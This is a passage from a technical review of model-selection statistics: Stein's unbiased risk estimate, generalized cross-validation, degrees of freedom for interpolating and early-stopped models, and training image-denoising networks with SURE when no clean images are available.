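In least squares the last term equals df, which gives back n − df. In the example the last term is 0.81n, so the divisor is 0.01n. This divisor makes the estimate correct when the data are pure noise, but it also multiplies any signal left in the residuals by 100. If the true means are not zero, the estimate becomes σ² plus the average of their squares. If the estimate keeps changing by large factors when computed at several training lengths, it is not measuring the noise.

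*Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) proposes an estimate for minimum-norm least squares that uses leave-one-out residuals, the errors in predicting each response from a fit to all the others. These are not zero even when the full fit is exact, and they need no refitting. With K = XXᵀ, the residual for observation i is

(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

The estimate of σ² is the sum of the squared leave-one-out residuals, divided by the sum of the squared entries of the matrix that turns the responses into these residuals. Its expected value is σ² plus a nonnegative term that depends on the true means. In simulations with 200 inputs and 25 to 175 observations, the bias was near zero when a few directions dominated the inputs, and always positive when the inputs were independent. When the input vectors of different observations are perpendicular, every leave-one-out prediction is zero, and the estimate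 is the average squared response. The same formula works for a network in the kernel regime, with the network's kernel matrix as K.

Even a perfect estimate of σ² would not help rank interpolators, because σ² is multiplied by the same n for all of them. The estimate does matter when comparing interpolators with models that leave residuals. Oliveira and colleagues list estimating σ² among the most important practical problems that their coupled bootstrap leaves open, although they expect that choosing a model requires a less accurate estimate of σ² than estimating the model's error does.

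### Leaving residuals on purpose

Early stopping and weight decay keep a network from fitting its training data exactly, so its degrees of freedom stay below n and SURE again differs between candidate models. This works well when the responses are noisy, because fitting the noise closely has little benefit.

The correction works less well when the noise is small. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, studied linear regression with more input variables than observations. They proved that as σ² goes to zero, any method whose training error is at least a constant times σ⁴ predicts worse than necessary, and its extra error on new inputs grows at least in proportion to the training error. If σ² is 0.01, σ⁴ is 0.0001, so up to that constant, the best training error is at most about 1% of the noise variance. Stopping when the training error reaches σ² would be much too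 early. The best fit also leaves residuals too small to give a reliable estimate of σ². The theorem covers only linear regression with low noise, but it implies that stopping early enough for SURE to work can reduce accuracy.

### Class labels

SURE assumes that each response is a true mean plus normal noise. When labels can only be 0 or 1, the data could not have contained a slightly larger label.

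The covariance formula for log loss still holds, but the covariance has no upper limit. Suppose each label has a true probability of 0.1 of being 1, and training pushes the fitted probability of every observed label to 1 − δ. Flipping a label then moves its fitted log-odds by 2·log((1 − δ)/δ), and the covariance is 0.09 times that. The optimism, which is twice the covariance, is 1.65 units of deviance per observation for δ = 0.01 and 4.97 for δ = 0.000001. The usual penalty, twice the degrees of freedom, is close to 2 per observation in both cases, which is somewhat too large for the first and far too small for the second. The true optimism keeps growing as long as training continues.

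Small perturbations can also leave the log loss without a minimum. If a random probe moves a label from 1 to 1.00001, the loss for that observation falls without limit as the fitted probability approaches 1, so the estimated degrees of freedom depend on when training stops. A practitioner can look for this by checking whether the largest log-odds on the training data are still growing.

A perfect fit would have needed infinitely large weights in Gao and Jojic's exclusive-or network, so they trained it towards 0.9 instead of 1. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, the log-odds of an exact fit change by only 4.4 when a label flips, and a small change to a target in either direction still gives a valid target. Training on squared error also avoids infinite log-odds, but every interpolator then has the same in-sample error again, 2μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) at each observation.

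### Dependence on the true function

An interpolator has n degrees of freedom whatever the true function is, and a linear smoother's degrees of freedom depend only on its smoothing matrix. If a network does not fit its training data exactly, its degrees of freedom can vary with the true function.

Janson and colleagues give a two-observation example in which the method keeps the larger response and sets the other to zero. With the method and noise unchanged, the degrees of freedom are close to 1 when one true mean is near zero and the other is large, and they approach 7 at the edge of the paper's plotted range, where both means are equally large.

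Trained networks also show this dependence. In Zhou and Landsittel's simulations with 1,000 observations, the gap in degrees of freedom between network-generated and random labels was 102 at a weight decay of 0.01, 62 at 0.05 and 42 at 0.1. A gap of 102 changes the corrected deviance by 0.2 per observation. With two hidden units instead of ten, the gap was about −3 at all three settings, so the dependence is much weaker in small networks.

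The architecture therefore doesn't determine the degrees of freedom, and a value measured on one data set can't be reused on another. Averaging the divergence over simulated data sets removes its random variation, but it requires knowing the true distribution of the data and fitting the network many times. Zhou and Landsittel fitted a small network two million times in one of their checks.

### Training that jumps

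SURE also requires the fit to have no jumps as the responses change, and ReLU networks do not guarantee this. Even one unit fitted to one observation can produce a jump. With an input of 1, the fitted value is the weight w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose gradient descent on half the squared error starts at w = 0.5 with a learning rate of 1.25. If the response is 0.101, the first step takes w to 0.00125, and later steps bring it to 0.101. If the response is 0.099, the first step takes w to −0.00125. The unit is then off and its gradient is zero, so the fitted value stays at 0. The fitted value therefore jumps by 0.1 as the response crosses 0.1.

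Suppose the response has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The slope of the fit is 1 above the jump and 0 below it, so the divergence averages 0.5. The covariance gives 1.30 degrees of freedom. The difference of 0.80 is the size of the jump times the density of the response at the jump.

As with the cutting rule, the optimism identity still holds with 1.30 in the penalty, and only Stein's shortcut through the slopes fails.

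Mikkelsen and Hansen (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators*, prove a general version for methods that divide the possible data into finitely many regions and change smoothly within each. The degrees of freedom equal the average divergence plus a term for each boundary between regions. They were able to estimate the boundary terms for least squares refitted on the inputs that the lasso selects. When the inputs are perpendicular, the result is

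df = (average number selected) − λ · (rate at which that average changes with λ)

In simulations, the resulting error estimate was more accurate than cross-validation. The shortcut relies on λ, which moves all the boundaries at once. In a ReLU network, the boundaries depend on which units switch on or off at each training step, and there are far too many to add up.

Smooth activation functions remove the jumps. *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020) found that they also reduce the differences between the predictions of retrained copies of a network, with accuracy equal to or better than ReLU's. On simulated data, *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) found the largest differences with ReLU, smaller ones with smooth activations and the smallest with purely linear units.

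But a differentiable fit can still be very steep. In the one-unit example, a smooth activation could replace the jump with a short, steep stretch, which a small perturbation would usually miss. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computed exact derivatives through whole training runs and found that they were often infinite and of little use for standard training. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, wider layers, batch normalization before the activation and scaled-down outputs made training respond more smoothly but slightly reduced accuracy.

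A practitioner could adapt a test from the same paper to labels. The test is to train the model three times, on the original data and on data moved one and two steps in the same direction, and check whether the weights change in the same direction both times. Exact derivatives take more computation. With 10,000 training steps and the paper's method of saving and replaying states, one derivative takes about as long as five training runs if each replay splits the run into ten segments.

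### Seed noise

Monte Carlo SURE compares two fits whose training responses differ by a small perturbation. Using the same random seed for both normally cancels other differences between the fits, but this can fail for networks.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained two networks identically except for one first-layer weight, which they changed by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The trained networks differed substantially, and such a change caused as much variation between runs as a new seed did. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) reproduced this result but found that it depends on how long the networks train.

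In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when this sensitivity arises. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, perturbed the copy's weights and continued training both on identical batches. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led to a different solution, while the same change later did not. Wider and shallower networks and a longer learning-rate warm-up reduced the effect but did not remove it.

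Perturbing a label changes the gradient from the first training step, so it acts like a small early change to the weights. However small the perturbation, the runs with and without it can end up as far apart as runs with two random seeds. In that case, the earlier calculation for mismatched seeds applies. For 5,000 observations with a noise variance of 1, and fitted values with a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, the noise in the estimated degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of about 5/h, which is 500 for h = 0.01 and 50 for h = 0.1.

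Gao and Jojic obtained consistent estimates with h = 0.00001, possibly because they pre-trained their layers. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. Seed noise also disappears at the training points when every run fits them exactly, so it mainly affects networks trained with early stopping or weight decay, which SURE could otherwise compare.

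One can measure the noise by retraining on the same labels after changing the last digit of one initial weight. If the fitted values change about as much as they do under the label perturbation, the estimate is mostly noise.

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise and smooths the fit. The seed is independent of the responses, so the fitted values from a network with a random seed have the same covariance with the responses as the average over all seeds, and therefore the same degrees of freedom. In the one-unit example, the jump lies at a fifth of the starting weight. If the starting weight is uniform between 0 and 1, the average fitted value is 5y² for responses y between 0 and 0.2, and y above that. This curve has no jumps, and its average slope of 0.98 equals its degrees of freedom. With a finite number of seeds, the average has many small jumps instead of one large one.

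### Retraining compared with a validation split

Averaging ten networks trained before the perturbation and ten trained after it requires 20 training runs per candidate. In the example with 5,000 observations and h = 0.1, this lowers the noise in the estimated degrees of freedom from 50 to 16. The difference between two candidates' corrections then has a standard deviation of about 0.009.

Holding out 500 of the 5,000 observations gives similar precision with one training per candidate. If two candidates' predictions typically differ by 0.1, noise in the held-out responses causes the difference between their errors to vary with a standard deviation of about 0.009. For ten candidates, the split requires ten slightly shorter trainings and a final fit on all the data, while the correction requires 200 trainings. The split also measures error on new inputs.

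One run per candidate is usually enough for the split, even though seeds change many individual predictions. Jordan trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times for 64 passes through the data, and test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. He estimated that most of this spread came from the limited size of the test set, since the variance of accuracy on the whole population of images was about 20 times smaller. He found larger real differences between runs with short training, with high learning rates and when fine-tuning a large language model.

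The split reduces the training data by 10% here, which can favour candidates that are slightly too inflexible. The loss would matter more with 200 observations, but networks fitted to so little data usually train quickly, and five-fold cross-validation needs only five fits per candidate.

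## Estimating error on new inputs

Nearly all the corrections described so far estimate in-sample error. The extension of wild refitting to new inputs is an exception, but its bound is too loose to use. Error on new inputs can be far higher than in-sample error when the number of parameters is close to the number of observations.

### The gap for least squares

For least squares with normally distributed inputs, both errors have exact formulas. Suppose the true mean is a linear function of d inputs, and we fit all d of them to n observations. The training error averages σ²·(1 − d/n), and the other two errors are

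in-sample error = σ² · (1 + d/n)

error on new inputs = σ² · (1 + d/(n − d − 1))

Subtracting the training error gives an in-sample optimism of 2σ²·d/n and an optimism on new inputs of σ²·[d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]. The table uses 100 observations and a noise variance of 1.

| Inputs | Training error | In-sample optimism | Optimism on new inputs | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
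| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 10.90 | 11.00 |

A regression with one input and no intercept shows where the difference comes from. The variance of the estimated slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared training inputs. The variance of a prediction is the slope's variance times the square of the input, so the variances at the n training inputs add up to exactly σ² and average σ²/n. This cancellation doesn't happen at a new input. If the training inputs happen to lie close to zero, the slope is estimated poorly, and the error is large at a new input further out. On average, the variance at a new input is σ²/(n − 2). With 90 inputs and 100 observations, some combination of the inputs almost certainly varies very little in the training set. Its estimated coefficient is then mostly noise, and a new observation can have a much larger value of that combination.

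This gap also affects tuning, because a criterion that targets in-sample error tends to choose regressions that are too large for prediction at new inputs. Adding an input with no effect on the response raises the in-sample error by 0.01, whether it is the 51st input or the 91st. The error on new inputs rises by 0.042 in the first case and by 1.4 in the second.

### Excess bias and excess variance

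Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write the optimism on new inputs as the in-sample optimism plus two terms, excess bias and excess variance. *Excess bias* is the squared bias at new inputs minus the squared bias at the training inputs. *Excess variance* is the same difference for the variance of the predictions.

In the table the linear model is correct, so there is no bias and the whole gap is excess variance:

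(σ²·d/n) · (d + 1)/(n − d − 1)

This is 0.52 for 50 inputs and 9.1 for 90. With normal inputs, it doesn't depend on the true function or on how the inputs are correlated. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the large-sample version also holds for many other input distributions. In their simulations, the formula was very accurate for uniform inputs but gave values that were much too low for inputs with both long tails and strong correlations.

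Predicting the mean of all n responses at every input gives excess bias but no excess variance, because the variance is σ²/n everywhere. The excess bias arises because the mean of 100 training responses lies slightly closer to the true means of those 100 observations than to the true means of new ones. If the true means have a variance of 4, the squared bias averages 3.96 at the training inputs and 4.04 at new ones, so the excess bias is 0.08. The k-nearest-neighbours method also has no excess variance, because it averages k responses wherever it predicts.

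Neither part can be negative for least squares, so its error on new inputs is never below its in-sample error. Ridge regression can have lower error on new inputs than in-sample. With a very heavy penalty, its fitted value at any input is nearly proportional to a sum of the training responses, each weighted by how similar its training input is to that input. Each training input is most similar to itself, so its fitted value contains a relatively large share of its own noise, while the fitted value at a new input has no such term. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 300 observations of 100 input variables that had no effect on the response. For penalties above about 250, the variance was smaller at new inputs than at the training inputs, and it approached 75% of the in-sample value as the penalty grew.

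These formulas lead to a simple correction for least squares, which adds the excess variance to Mallows's penalty. With 100 observations and 50 inputs, it was by far the most accurate method when the true function was linear. When the function was not linear, its mean squared error reached ten times that of leave-one-out cross-validation. The correction leaves out excess bias, which does not show up in the training error either.

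### Generalized cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation accounts for both excess bias and excess variance without a formula for either. It averages the squared leave-one-out residuals, which normally takes n fits, but a single fit is enough for least squares, ridge regression and other linear smoothers that minimise squared error plus a fixed penalty.

To see why, let m be the prediction for observation i from a fit to the other n − 1 observations. Now put observation i back, but with the invented response m. The fit already passes through this point, so the point adds nothing to the squared error, and the same fit is still the minimum. The full smoother, applied to the data with yᵢ replaced by m, therefore has the fitted value m at observation i. Because the smoother is linear, replacing yᵢ by m also changes the original fitted value by Sᵢᵢ·(m − yᵢ). This gives

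m = ŷᵢ + Sᵢᵢ·(m − yᵢ)

and solving for the leave-one-out error gives

yᵢ − m = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

Generalized cross-validation (GCV), which Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces each Sᵢᵢ with the average of them all, df/n:

GCV = training error / (1 − df/n)²

The GCV formula does not include the noise variance. When df/n is small, 1/(1 − df/n)² is close to 1 + 2·df/n, so GCV is close to the training error plus 2·(training error)·df/n, which is the usual optimism correction with each candidate's own training error in place of σ². When the true means are linear in the inputs, GCV for least squares with p inputs averages σ²/(1 − p/n). With 100 observations, this average is 1.11σ² for 10 inputs, 2.00σ² for 50 and 10.0σ² for 90, while the true errors on new inputs are 1.11σ², 2.02σ² and 11.0σ².

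In the earlier ridge example with 50 observations, λ = 1 gives a training error of 1.854 and 3.252 degrees of freedom, so GCV is 1.854/(1 − 3.252/50)² = 2.120. The table compares this value with the corrected error, which uses the true noise variance of 2.

| λ | Corrected error | GCV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.160 | 2.174 |
| 1 | 2.114 | 2.120 |
| 4 | 2.135 | 2.144 |
| 25 | 2.886 | 2.939 |

The choice is λ = 1 either way, and a finer grid also puts the lowest GCV near λ = 1.75.

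Not knowing σ² makes the estimate noisier when the number of inputs p is large relative to the number of observations n. A correction with a known σ² adds a fixed amount to the training error of least squares. GCV multiplies the training error by 1/(1 − p/n)², so it multiplies the sampling noise too. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that when p is half of n, the variance of the GCV estimate is about 16 times that of the estimate with a known σ².

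Replacing the Sᵢᵢ with their average is harmless if the Sᵢᵢ are similar. For the constant prediction above, every Sᵢᵢ is 1/n. With a noise variance of 1, GCV averages 5.05, the correct error on new inputs, while the in-sample error is 4.97. But suppose one observation has an unusual input, with Sᵢᵢ = 0.9 when the average is 0.1. If its residual is 1, its leave-one-out error is 10, but in GCV it is only 1.11.

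Rosset and Tibshirani found that a close relative of GCV was slightly more accurate than leave-one-out cross-validation in almost all their simulations, even when the true function was nonlinear. The exception was a simulation with ten normal inputs and an extremely nonlinear function, where the Sᵢᵢ varied too much. They also tried combining the known excess variance with an estimate of the excess bias from the leave-one-out errors. With 50 inputs, this beat leave-one-out cross-validation by less than 1%.

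### More parameters than observations

SURE cannot rank interpolators, and GCV seems to be even less use, because its formula becomes 0/0 for them. For ridge regression, however, the formula has a limit as the penalty goes to zero. Let K = XXᵀ, as before. The residuals are λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, and 1 − df/n is λ times the average diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹. The factor λ² cancels, leaving

GCV = average of [(K + λI)⁻¹y]ᵢ² / (average diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹)²

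At λ = 0 this is the earlier leave-one-out formula for minimum-norm least squares, with the separate diagonal entries replaced by their average.

GCV can distinguish between models that fit the training data exactly. For example, with 100 responses of pure noise with variance 1 and 300 independent standard normal features, minimum-norm least squares has an error of 1.50 on new inputs, and GCV averages about 1.51. With 1,000 features, both are about 1.11.

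Several theorems show that GCV converges to the error on new inputs as the numbers of observations and inputs grow in proportion. The convergence holds for all penalties in a range at once, so the penalty with the lowest GCV eventually predicts as well as the best one in the range. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, traces how the conditions have weakened. An early proof assumed uncorrelated inputs with equal variances and random coefficients. In 2021 Pratik Patil and co-authors allowed correlated inputs, fixed coefficients, and penalties that are zero or negative. (A negative penalty can be best when inputs outnumber observations. The many weak inputs already shrink the fit as a ridge penalty would, and a negative λ removes some of that shrinkage.)

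Shinkyu lets the true function be slightly nonlinear, provided the nonlinear part fades as the sample grows. A 2022 result allows a nonlinear part that does not fade, but it places stricter limits on the tails of the responses. In Shinkyu's simulations, with 100 observations and between 10 and 4,000 inputs, ridge tuned by GCV predicted about as well as ridge with the best possible penalty. GCV-tuned ridge also did considerably better than the lasso tuned by ten-fold cross-validation, though all the true coefficients were equal, which favours ridge. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) shows that the largest error of GCV over a fixed range of positive penalties shrinks like 1/√n.

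### Tests on kernels from real networks

These theorems mostly assume that each input vector is a linear mixture of independent components. That describes images poorly, so Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on features from real image classifiers. They used ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, most of them pretrained on a large image collection. For each image they computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, then ran ridge regression on these gradients, with the class labels coded as numbers, for five data sets and many sample sizes and penalties.

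More than 90% of the GCV estimates were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. On every data set, their correlation with the true error across sample sizes and penalties was at least 0.979. A formula based only on the eigenvalues of the kernel had correlations between 0.08 and 0.98, and a measure based on the size of the coefficients had negative correlations. GCV was also accurate near the best penalty, which matters most for tuning. It was least accurate for small penalties. This is consistent with the error bound that Wei and colleagues proved, which grows in proportion to 1/λ. Their proof assumes a hypothesis about random matrices that they could check only indirectly on this data.

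They also explain why methods that start from σ² have trouble in such problems. With enough inputs, noisy responses look exactly like noiseless responses from a more complicated function, so you cannot tell the two apart from the training data. GCV does not need to tell them apart because it estimates the total error.

The result covers regression on a network's gradients at a fixed set of weights, not ordinary training, in which the gradients change. On CIFAR-100, the regression misclassified 19.0% of test images, compared with 15.9% after further training of the whole network. GCV could therefore be used to tune the regression, but its estimate is little help in deciding how long to train the network itself.

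*Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) uses GCV in a similar way for kernels computed from quantum states. The theoretical formula for the test error requires the population covariance matrix, but GCV requires only the training sample.

### Early stopping

Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, is also a linear smoother. Its matrix and degrees of freedom can be computed at every step, so one could use them in the GCV formula to decide when to stop. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that the resulting error estimate is wrong at almost every stopping time. The proof covers an idealized case with independent normal inputs, a linear true function and very small steps.

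The derivation of the leave-one-out formula assumes that adding a point on the fitted curve does not change the fit. This assumption fails for gradient descent because the added point lies on the final curve but not on the curves at earlier steps, so it changes the path of the coefficients from the first step.

For pure noise, we can calculate the size of the problem. Let rⱼ be the fraction of the response that the fit leaves in the residual along direction j. GCV then averages

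σ² · (average of rⱼ²) / (average of rⱼ)²

As a ridge penalty goes to zero, the fractions shrink in fixed proportions and the ratio approaches a limit. With gradient descent, each fraction shrinks exponentially at its own rate, so after long training almost all of the residual lies along the slowest direction. If one fraction out of 100 is 0.01 and the others are nearly zero, the average of the squares is 0.000001 and the square of the average is 0.00000001. GCV then averages 100σ², even though the true error can be close to σ². In a simulation with 3,000 observations and 6,000 inputs, Patil, Wu and Tibshirani found that GCV was very inaccurate, while leave-one-out cross-validation was accurate along the whole path.

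They also proved that leave-one-out cross-validation converges to the true error at all steps at once, without assuming that the true function is linear. Retraining n times takes a lot of computation, but for squared error they give a faster way to get exactly the same estimates. Five-fold cross-validation is a risky substitute when there are nearly as many input variables as observations, because each fit uses only 80% of the data. Least squares with 70 input variables has an error of 3.4σ² on new inputs when fit to 100 observations, but an average error of 8.8σ² when fit to 80.

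### Corrections along the training path

A better correction treats each step separately. At every step, gradient descent moves the coefficients a little towards fitting observation i, by an amount proportional to that observation's residual. This movement lowers the observation's own residual at later steps, and it would not have happened if we had left the observation out. The correction adds the effect back:

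corrected residual at step t = residual at step t + Σ (weight for step s) · (residual at step s)

The sum runs over the earlier steps s, and the average of the squared corrected residuals estimates the error on new inputs.

Suppose the coefficients start at zero, and the first step adds the learning rate times the average product of response and input. With p independent inputs of variance 1, the weight of an observation's own response in its fitted value is about the learning rate times p/n. For a learning rate of 0.1, 100 observations and 200 inputs, this is 0.2. If an observation has a response of 5 and a residual of 4.2 after the step, its own response raised its fitted value by about 0.2 · 5 = 1. Without that response, the prediction would have been −0.2, so the corrected residual is 4.2 + 1 = 5.2.

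*Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models* (Bellec and Tan, 2024) derives such estimates for gradient descent on squared error, including the variant that solves the lasso. A follow-up, *Estimating Generalization Performance Along the Trajectory of Proximal SGD in Robust Regression* (Tan and Bellec, 2024), covers training in batches and losses that limit the influence of outliers. With batches, an observation needs correcting only for the steps that used it. A direct extension of the earlier estimate worked poorly for small batches, so Tan and Bellec also use the observations outside each batch.

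Their estimate equals the squared distance from the true means at new inputs plus the average squared noise in the training data. The noise term is the same for every candidate, so the estimate can rank stopping times, learning rates, batch sizes and penalties.

SURE applies Stein's lemma to the noise, so it assumes that the noise is normal. The corrections in this method apply the same kind of argument to the inputs, so the inputs must be normal, but the noise can have tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. The true function must also be linear, although the covariance of the inputs can be unknown. The theory assumes each batch is a fixed share of the data, which fits batches of 500 from 2,000 observations much better than batches of 128 from 50,000.

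*Generalization Error Estimation for Primal-Dual Algorithms in Non-Smooth Regression* (Tan and Bellec, August 2026) extends the approach to losses with corners, such as absolute error. Ordinary gradient descent does not work for these losses. Primal-dual algorithms do, by updating a second list of numbers alongside the coefficients, one per observation. The correction adds up past values of these numbers instead of past residuals. The guarantees again require normal inputs and a linear true function, and they hold for a fixed number of steps as the data grow. For one method, a version of ridge regression whose loss is the square root of the sum of squared errors, Tan and Bellec prove that the estimates remain valid for some non-normal inputs. Their simulations agree with the theory and suggest that the same is true more widely. None of these results covers models that are nonlinear in their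 weights, such as ordinary networks.

### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Earlier, a comparison with least squares gave in-sample degrees of freedom their meaning. Patil and colleagues, in their paper on overparameterized models, make the same comparison for new inputs. Their reference is least squares on d normal inputs with a correct linear model. A method's degrees of freedom for new inputs are the value of d that solves

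optimism on new inputs / σ² = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

With 100 observations, an optimism of 1.52σ² gives d = 50. The value of d always lies between 0 and n − 1, because the right side of the equation grows without limit as d approaches n − 1.

This measure distinguishes the two interpolators in the pure-noise example. With 100 observations, minimum-norm least squares has an optimism of 1.50 with 300 input variables and 1.11 with 1,000, or about 50 and 41 degrees of freedom. An interpolator has zero training error and an error of at least σ² on new inputs, so however well it predicts, it has at least about 0.38n degrees of freedom for new inputs, or 38 in this example.

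Patil and colleagues use the measure to reinterpret *double descent*, in which the error on new inputs peaks when the number of parameters reaches the number of observations and then falls again. In their earlier example of minimum-norm least squares on 100 observations, the degrees of freedom for new inputs decline once there are more than 100 inputs. Plotting the error against these degrees of freedom places each interpolator next to a regression with fewer inputs than observations. The model with the lowest error has fairly few degrees of freedom.

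The measure has two versions. The *emergent* version uses the actual responses, so bias at new inputs raises it. The *intrinsic* version replaces the responses with pure noise and measures only how strongly the method overfits. In the earlier example, with 100 observations, a noise variance of 1 and true means with a variance of 4, the constant prediction has 1.0 intrinsic and 4.8 emergent degrees of freedom. The emergent count is calculated from the gap between its error on new inputs, 5.05, and its training error, 4.95. For linear smoothers that minimise squared error plus a penalty, the emergent version is never smaller than the intrinsic one.

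Neither version of the degrees of freedom can replace held-out data, because the definition starts from the optimism on new inputs, which we have to estimate first. Patil and colleagues suggest estimating the error by cross-validation and subtracting the training error. They also need σ², and propose using the error of the best available model in its place. Computing the degrees of freedom this way requires the cross-validated errors, which are already enough to choose a candidate. The degrees of freedom are useful for describing a fitted model, for example to explain why a network with a million weights behaves like a small regression.

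### Complexity without the responses

In May 2026, Allerbo and Schön objected in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that measures of this kind do not change steadily with model size. In their linear regressions, the degrees of freedom for new inputs peaked when the number of input variables equalled the number of observations. In polynomial and kernel regression, the measures also tended to rise and fall as the polynomial degree or kernel width changed. The peak follows from the definition, since the error on new inputs peaks at the same place. Patil and colleagues want the decline beyond the peak because it reflects better prediction, so the disagreement is mostly about what "complexity" should mean.

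Allerbo and Schön propose the *feature-similarity complexity*, defined as one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. It is close to 0 when the feature vectors are nearly parallel, because the prediction at one input then almost fixes the predictions at the others, and close to 1 when they are nearly perpendicular, because the model can then fit each input separately. For a neural network, the features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, so the complexity can change during training.

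For k-nearest neighbours, the measure is

1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1)

With 200 observations, this is 1 for k = 1, 0.95 for k = 10 and 0 for k = 200. Allerbo and Schön prove that it also rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel and with each new split in a decision tree. For models with fixed features, its expected value does not depend on the number of observations, and computing it does not require responses or refitting.

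These properties make the measure unsuitable for tuning most hyperparameters. Allerbo and Schön intend it to describe the set of available functions rather than the one that training selects. A ridge penalty changes the coefficients but not the features, so all four penalties in the ridge example have the same complexity. The measure also does not track the error on new inputs. For p independent standard normal inputs and no intercept, it equals 1 − 1/p. In the pure-noise example, it rises from 0.997 with 300 inputs to 0.999 with 1,000, while the error on new inputs falls from 1.50 to 1.11.

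## Tuning denoising networks without clean images

Tuning a network with SURE usually requires retraining it on perturbed responses, and the resulting score applies only to the training inputs. Neither problem arises when the network denoises images.

### Why denoising fits the assumptions

Each pixel of a noisy image can be treated as one observation. The response yᵢ is the recorded brightness, the true mean μᵢ is the brightness without noise, and the fitted value ŷᵢ is the brightness in the denoised image. The network takes the whole noisy image y as its input, so the responses are also the input. If the network was trained on other images, its weights don't depend on the noise in this one, so the network is a fixed function of y.

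In-sample error is the right measure for denoising, because the goal is to recover the true brightness of the pixels already recorded. Denoising work uses the risk version of SURE, which estimates the squared distance from the clean image. Averaging SURE over several noisy images not used in training also estimates the error on new images, so the usual gap between in-sample error and error on new inputs disappears.

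The noise in images is often suitable for SURE too. Electronic noise in a sensor is close to Gaussian, and its variance can be measured by photographing a uniform target. Noise from counting photons grows with brightness, so SURE needs a separate variance for each pixel or a transformation of the data.

A ReLU network is a continuous function of its input, even though training can make its output a discontinuous function of the training labels. Stein's lemma therefore applies, since it allows kinks but not jumps. Estimating the divergence also takes little computation, because Monte Carlo SURE needs only one random probe per image, which requires one extra pass through the network.

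### SURE as a training loss

Papers on denoising report the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. For brightness values from 0 to 255 it is

10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

An increase of 1 decibel means about 21% less squared error, and an increase of 3 decibels halves it.

Denoising networks normally learn from pairs of clean and noisy images by minimising the squared distance between the output and the clean image. In 2018 two groups independently replaced this distance with SURE, which requires only the noisy images. The loss for each image is the risk version of SURE, with the divergence estimated from one random probe. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights.

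In *Training deep learning based denoisers without ground truth data*, Soltanayev and Chun (2018) first trained a small network on 55,000 handwritten digits with added noise of standard deviation 25 or 50. Training with SURE gave 28.35 decibels at the lower noise level and 25.23 at the higher, compared with 28.35 and 25.24 for training on clean images. Training the same network to reproduce the noisy images, with no divergence penalty, gave only 25.07 and 19.85.

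They then trained DnCNN, a 17-layer convolutional network, on patches from 400 photographs. The table shows the average ratio on 12 standard test images and includes BM3D, a conventional method that needs no training, for comparison.

| Noise standard deviation | BM3D | DnCNN, SURE | DnCNN, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.97 | 30.09 | 30.42 |
| 50 | 26.67 | 26.67 | 27.16 |
| 75 | 24.89 | 24.70 | 25.30 |

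Training with SURE instead of clean images raised the squared error by roughly 8% at the lowest noise level and 15% at the highest. Some of this gap may come from the set-up, because the clean-image training drew new noise in every pass through the data, while the SURE training had a single noisy copy of each image. Adding the noisy test images to the SURE training set, which is legitimate because it involves no clean images, improved the results by 0.04 to 0.12 decibels.

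Metzler, Mousavi and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator*, found a similar gap. On six test images with noise of standard deviation 25, their SURE-trained DnCNN scored 0.1 to 0.6 decibels lower than the version trained on clean images and beat BM3D on three of the six. Training took 8.1 hours instead of 4.3 because each step needs two passes through the network.

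The step size for the probe mattered more in the larger network. Soltanayev and Chun could use any value from 0.0000001 to 0.01 for the digits, but they had to tune it for DnCNN, where the best value was proportional to the noise level.

Denoising is the easiest case because every pixel has its own measurement. Metzler and colleagues also reconstructed images from fewer measurements than pixels. For this problem, a generalised SURE estimates only the error in the part of the image that the measurements determine. On one test image with a fifth as many measurements as pixels, training with it reached 24.7 decibels, against 31.0 for training on clean images. They reached 29.5 decibels with a network that turns the reconstruction into a series of denoising problems with known noise levels, applying ordinary SURE to each.

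### Use in 2025 and 2026

SURE is still used as a training loss. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) repeated its main experiment using a denoiser trained with SURE on noisy images alone, and the results were similar to those from the denoiser trained on clean images.

SURE is now one of several ways to learn from noisy data. Given two independent noisy photographs of each scene, a network can learn to predict one from the other, even if the noise distribution is unknown. With only one photograph and a known σ², adding noise can create two independent copies, as in the coupled bootstrap. *Blind-spot* networks predict each pixel only from its neighbours, so they don't require a known variance, but they discard the pixel's own measurement.

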